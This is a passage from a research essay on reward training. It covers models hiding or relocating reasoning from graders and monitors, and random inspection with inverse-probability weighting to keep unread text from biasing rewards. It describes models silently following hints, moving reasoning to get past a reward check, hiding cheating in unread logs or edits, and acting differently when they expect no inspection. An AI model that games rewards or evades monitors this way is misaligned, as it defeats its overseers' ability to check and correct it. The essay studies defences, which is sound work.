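This is better evidence than transcripts because it doesn't depend on a model writing down its reasons. It still may not apply to a released model, since the main trend comes from a single training run without safety training, the tasks were mostly short, and fine-tuning on the documents could have changed more than the intended belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary by the same team, adds that a model can reason about graders and then ignore what they want.

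These beliefs were about what graders *reward*, not which part of an output they *read*, which limits what the experiment can show about relocation. A model that cares about what graders reward would have a reason to care about what they read, but the experiment doesn't test whether it does. The same method could test this with different documents, teaching one copy of the model that graders read only the reasoning and the other that they read only the final report.

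### When a task needs written reasoning

None of the loan rule, the edited tests and the broken promise requires a model to work out several steps in writing. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that this makes a large difference. They gave Gemini models questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint was easy to use, the models often followed it without saying so. When using the hint took several steps, hiding it was much harder. A later replication with newer models from several companies found the same pattern. Every model silently gave the hinted answer at least somewhat more often with a simple hint than with no hint, but complex hints made little difference to that rate.

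METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It treats the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a report of everything that led to an answer. A scratchpad can leave out much and still contain the parts that a hard task requires. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that, at least for now, models would find complex exploits much harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly.

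Omission is well supported for simple behavior but much less so for complicated plans. However, a model that has to write its working somewhere could still relocate it. If writing it in one place lowers the reward, training favors writing it in another available place.

Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, where they tried to make reasoning models cheaper to run by training them to think at length only when a problem requires it. The basic reward gives 2 points for a right answer with an empty thinking section and 1 point for a right answer after thinking. A wrong answer loses 1 point if the thinking section is empty and scores 0 otherwise. The code that assigns the reward checks only the start of the response to see whether the thinking section is empty, so a model can leave it empty and do all its thinking in the answer.

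Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time when it reasons in writing, wherever it writes, and 20% of the time when it doesn't:

| | Expected reward | With a limit on answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in the thinking section | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Doesn't reason in writing | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Reasons in the answer | 0.8 | −2 |

If $p$ is the chance of success with written reasoning, moving the reasoning into the answer gives an average reward of $3p - 1$, while leaving it in the thinking section gives $p$. Moving it therefore gives a higher average reward whenever $p$ is above one half.

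In the experiment, Gan and colleagues looked for words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in answers that followed an empty thinking section, as a sign that the model was still thinking. These words appeared in 3.9% of such answers after 100 updates, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. They then checked length as well, deducting 2 points from an answer without thinking if it was more than twice as long as the average solution written after thinking. With this penalty, the words appeared in 5.1% of answers without thinking after 500 updates.

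Other results suggest that the reasoning moved back into the thinking section. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a model trained with an earlier method that had no length limit left the thinking section empty in 22.8% of its responses. Those responses averaged 10,845 tokens, nearly as many as the 11,976 for responses with thinking. The model trained with the limit left the section empty in 1.7% of its responses, and those averaged 995 tokens. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

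The models did move their reasoning in response to a change in what the reward code inspected. This got around a rule about format but did no harm beyond wasting computation, since anyone who read the answer could see the reasoning. The models were small, the tasks were mathematical, and counting telltale words is a rough measure. Gan and colleagues could also stop the behavior with a simple length limit, because ten thousand tokens of working are easy to detect. A short plan to cheat, placed in a file or a long log that nobody reads, would be much harder to detect by length.

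None of these experiments tests that case. A test would need a task too complicated for the model to cheat on without written planning, a monitor that reads the reasoning, and another place to write that the monitor doesn't read. If the model wrote its plan in the other place, then moved it back to the reasoning when the monitor read the other place instead, that would be the kind of relocation people worry about.

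## Would random inspection make the default harmless?

A log that nobody reads is a good hiding place because it has no chance of being inspected. Suppose a developer instead reads a random tenth of everything the model writes, including logs. A method from survey statistics can then be used to score the other nine tenths so that the default doesn't affect the average score.

### Scoring with a known chance of inspection

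Let $m$ be a part's default score, $r$ the judgment it would get, and $p$ its chance of inspection. The part scores $m$ if nobody inspects it and

$$m + \frac{r-m}{p}$$

if somebody does. Dividing by $p$ lets each inspected part stand in for the similar parts that nobody read. The average score is

$$(1-p)\,m + p\left(m + \frac{r-m}{p}\right) = r$$

whatever $m$ is. The default affects only the variance, which is $(r-m)^2(1-p)/p$.

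A harmful part with $r = -2$ and $p = 0.1$ scores 0 or −20 when $m = 0$, with a standard deviation of 6. With an estimate of $m = -1.5$, it scores −1.5 or −6.5, and the standard deviation falls to 1.5. A good estimate reduces the noise, while a bad one increases it but doesn't bias the result.

The earlier example with X and Y shows what this does and doesn't fix. Y is truly better by 3 points, but its advantage is in the parts that went unjudged. Suppose the evaluator still reads the first two parts of each response every time, and now also reads each of the other parts with a 10% chance:

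| Default | Average lead of Y over X | Standard deviation of the lead | How often X still ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 7.3 | 73% |
| Inherited | 3 | 9.7 | 66% |
| Worst-case | 3 | 14.1 | 81% |
| Inferred | 3 | 2.0 | 0% |

Every default now gives the right average. To reduce the standard deviation of that average to 1, a developer would need about 4 comparisons with the inferred default, 54 with the zero default and 198 with the worst-case default.

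The last column matters for algorithms that do more than add and subtract rewards. Usually nobody reads the parts that would reveal the difference, so X still ranks first, and a few very large corrections make up for this. GRPO removes the size of those corrections when it divides by the standard deviation. If X and Y are the only responses in the group, the higher one gets +1 and the lower one −1, however far apart they are. Under the zero default, Y's advantage averages −0.46, so training still favors X, the worse response.

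A developer can avoid this by not dividing, or by inspecting all or none of the group and applying the correction to the update instead of the reward. Similarly, *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) normalizes trusted and estimated scores separately before combining the gradients, because mixing the rewards first gives a different update.

### From surveys to reward training

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) credit the division by $p$ to Horvitz and Thompson (1952) and its combination with a prediction to Cassel and colleagues (1976). Machine learning researchers now call the combined method prediction-powered inference. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) shows that its basic formula for an average is identical to the 1976 one and complains that the newer literature doesn't fully acknowledge this, but the original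 paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), does name the older estimator. The version in which each item has a different chance of being inspected comes from *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024).

Many researchers use the method to evaluate AI systems, with a small number of human scores correcting a judge model's scores, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes. Its use in training is newer. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) use related formulas to protect against a wrong preference model or reference policy, which is a different problem from unread text.

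Frankel and colleagues come closer. They have trusted labels for a few prompts and a teacher model's labels for the rest. They prove that an unbiased correction generally leaves noise that shrinks only with the number of trusted labels $n$, no matter how many estimates the developer adds. Their method therefore accepts some bias. It gives the correction a weight of

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

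where $B$ is the bias that the teacher causes in the update and $S$ measures the noise that its labels can't explain. The full correction has $a = 1$. If the teacher is good and labels are scarce, $a$ is close to zero, so it is better to leave most of the default's bias in place than to remove it with a very noisy correction.

In one test, people had labeled 1% of the preference pairs, and the teacher's labels for the rest were wrong 20% of the time. A reward model trained this way got 77% of new pairs right, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the human labels alone. With GRPO on grade-school mathematics and trusted rewards for 5% of prompts, the method scored 72.1%, about 1.5 to 2 points above the unbiased one. The method also beat human labels alone, by 71% to 66%, when the teacher agreed with people only half the time, which is no better than chance, so some of the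 gain needs another explanation. These experiments left whole prompts unlabeled, so they don't test random inspection of parts within an output.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires that the developer know each part's chance of inspection. If the developer divides by $\hat p$ when the true chance is $p$, the average score is wrong by

$$(m-r)\left(1-\frac{p}{\hat p}\right)$$

Dudík and colleagues prove this result for their estimator, which is called doubly robust because the error disappears if either the estimate or the assumed chance is right. Suppose annotators are meant to read 10% of all passages, but skim so much that they read only 2% of those near the end. A harmful passage there, with $r = -2$, gets an average reward of −0.4 under the zero default and −1.6 with an estimate of −1.5.

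If $p$ is zero, the score is always $m$, so the default determines it entirely. This happens when a developer never shows reasoning to graders. Parisi and colleagues' proof for the learned table likewise requires every reward to be visible sometimes. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which chooses items to label one after another, has to guarantee each remaining item a minimum chance of selection. A very small chance technically meets the condition but makes the scores extremely noisy. At $p = 0.001$, the harmful part under the zero default would score −2,000 one time in a thousand, and its score would have a standard deviation of 63.

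The default must also not depend on which parts are drawn for inspection. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) makes this a condition for the same kind of estimator in experiments. A developer who trains an estimator and corrects it on the same inspected parts will underestimate its errors, because the estimator was fitted to those parts. Splitting the inspected parts into two sets, one for training and one for correction, avoids this.

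Random inspection also can't correct the judge's errors. If a judge always rates a concealed failure as a success, the average converges to that mistaken verdict, whatever the default. Random errors average out, but they add $\sigma^2/p$ to the variance, where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. At $p = 0.1$, this term is ten times the variance of the judge's errors. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, which would make these errors less of a concern. But it doesn't establish which errors cause which outcomes, and its reference judge could be wrong too.

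Finally, the model must not be able to tell what will be inspected. Suppose it writes something worth +1 in the parts it expects to be inspected and −2 elsewhere. If it always predicts correctly, the average score is +1 for any $m$ and any $p$, while the true average at $p = 0.1$ is −1.7. The developer can prevent this in training by choosing at random what to inspect after the model has finished writing. That doesn't help if the model behaves differently after deployment, where it may have good reason to think nobody is checking.

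The model could still learn that some places are inspected less often. If the developer divides each penalty by the true chance of inspection at that place, moving a harmful passage to a less-inspected place doesn't improve the model's average score. With the skimming annotators, though, moving the passage to the end cuts the average penalty from 2 to 0.4. The model could learn to do this without any information about annotators.

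### Audits and deterrence

Economists use similar arithmetic to study audits. If cheating brings a gain $g$, and an audit with probability $p$ leads to a penalty $F$, the average payoff is $g - pF$. Cheating is unattractive when

$$pF > g$$

With a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of an audit, the penalty must exceed 10.

The inspection-weighted score sets a suitable penalty automatically. Under the zero default, the harmful part reduces the score by 20 points when someone inspects it, or by 2 on average. Including it therefore lowers the average total if it raises the reward for the rest of the output by less than 2. The average penalty stays at 2 for any $p$ above zero, so in principle a developer could inspect very little and still deter harmful content.

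But a taxpayer can read about a penalty and decide not to risk it, while a policy ordinarily learns from the penalties its own outputs receive. Suppose a model hides a harmful plan in one output out of 10,000, and the developer inspects 1% of outputs. A million outputs contain about 100 such plans, and there is a 37% chance that nobody inspects any of them. If so, training only rewards the plans. They become more common, so an inspection will probably find one eventually, but by then the habit may be well established.

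GRPO weakens deterrence further. Suppose one response in a group of 64 cheats and the other 63 earn equal rewards. The cheating response gets an advantage of about +7.9 if nobody inspects it, even if its gain is tiny. If someone does, it gets about −7.9, whether the penalty is 20 points or 2,000. With a 10% chance of inspection, its average advantage is +6.3. No penalty can deter cheating here unless the developer inspects more than half of the responses. An algorithm that only subtracts the group's average doesn't have this problem.

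A penalty also deters only what the inspector can recognize. The monitor in Baker and colleagues' coding experiment inspected all of the model's reasoning but never read its edits, and it didn't deter cheating in them. The audit calculation applies to the edits only if the inspection covers them.

### Choosing what to inspect

If every part is equally likely to be inspected, most inspections go to parts that the default already scores accurately. Zrnic and Candès show that, for a fixed budget, the result is least noisy when each item's chance of inspection is proportional to the typical size of the error in its estimate. In their experiments on survey, census and protein data, this could save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need.

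The difficulty is that the developer has to guess where the errors are. Suppose an output has 100 parts and the developer can inspect ten on average. The estimates are off by 2 for ten hard parts and by 0.1 for the rest. The table gives the standard deviation of the total score, first when the developer knows which parts are hard, and then when five more hard parts look easy:

| Inspection | Hard parts known | Five more hard parts missed |
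|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every part | 19.2 | 23.4 |
| Chance proportional to expected error | 6.6 | 24.5 |
| Average of the two chances | 8.6 | 18.7 |

Targeting does worse than uniform inspection if it misses five parts. Each of those parts has only a 3.4% chance of inspection, so the correction is very large when one is inspected. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same problem in a survey on presidential approval, where a poorly trained model gave inaccurate uncertainty scores. They recommend mixing targeted and uniform sampling in proportions that depend on how good the uncertainty scores are.

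All three rows rely on dividing by each part's own chance of inspection. Without that step, inspecting some parts more often than others distorts the average. Suppose an estimator makes confident predictions for 900 solutions, of which 2% are flawed, and uncertain predictions for 100, of which half are flawed. The true share of flawed solutions is 6.8%. If a developer labels 90 of the uncertain solutions and 10 of the confident ones, about 45% of the labeled solutions will be flawed. Giving each labeled uncertain solution a weight of 1.11 and each labeled confident one a weight of 90 brings the average back to 6.8%.

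### Active selection for process reward models

Research on process reward models (PRMs) has mostly used targeting to save labels, without this correction. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a small PRM to score 1,000 solutions per problem and used the scores to choose which to label. Of the chosen solutions, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained. A high-scoring solution with a wrong answer is informative because the PRM must have missed at least one mistake in it. They estimated that this made labeling 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions uniformly. The labels in this experiment came from a larger PRM, not from people. Retraining the small PRM during the process was unstable and brought no improvement.

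Whether such selection needs correcting depends on what the label means. An annotator can judge from the text whether a step is sound, so the label should be the same however the solution was chosen. But an outcome reward model learns how often similar solutions succeed, and choosing mostly failures changes that frequency. Lightman and colleagues therefore considered PRM800K's solutions unsuitable as the only training data for their outcome model.

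Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, select solutions by uncertainty instead. Their process reward model (PRM) makes several predictions for each step. A stronger model labels a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, the predictions disagree or their average is too close to 50%. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched training on the fully labeled pool at half the labeling cost, with an F1 score of 67.3 on ProcessBench, and beat random selection at the same budget by 3.3 points. Applied to more than a million solutions, it reached 75.0, which was 1.5 points above the Qwen team's PRM, at an estimated 6% of that model's labeling cost.

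The method never labels a solution that the PRM is confident about, so $p$ is zero for those solutions at selection. This is efficient on a fixed test but risky if the PRM later supplies rewards. A policy benefits most from text that the PRM confidently overrates, such as the single opening remark that earned 0.98 in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiment. A developer who labels only uncertain cases wouldn't check that remark. A developer who also spent part of the budget on random draws would have some chance of inspecting it, and would probably find it quickly once the policy used it often.

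Random inspection may not be enough if the default stays in place everywhere else. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on mathematics problems using the most common answer in each group as a substitute for the correct one. The substitutes became less accurate as training reinforced their errors, and performance collapsed. Replacing a limited number of them, chosen at random, with correct answers didn't prevent the collapse. It worked much better to replace those where the correct answer would most change the advantages, but finding them exactly requires already knowing the answers. Their practical method predicts which cases these are, verifies 20% of the problems and discards other doubtful ones. It consistently beat training on the substitutes alone.

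The failure of random selection is consistent with the formula. Without the division by $p$, a part's average score is $(1-p)m + pr$, so with a fifth of the answers verified, the default would still have 80% of the weight. Wang and colleagues didn't test a weighted correction, which would have removed that bias but added noise, so its effect on training stability is unknown.
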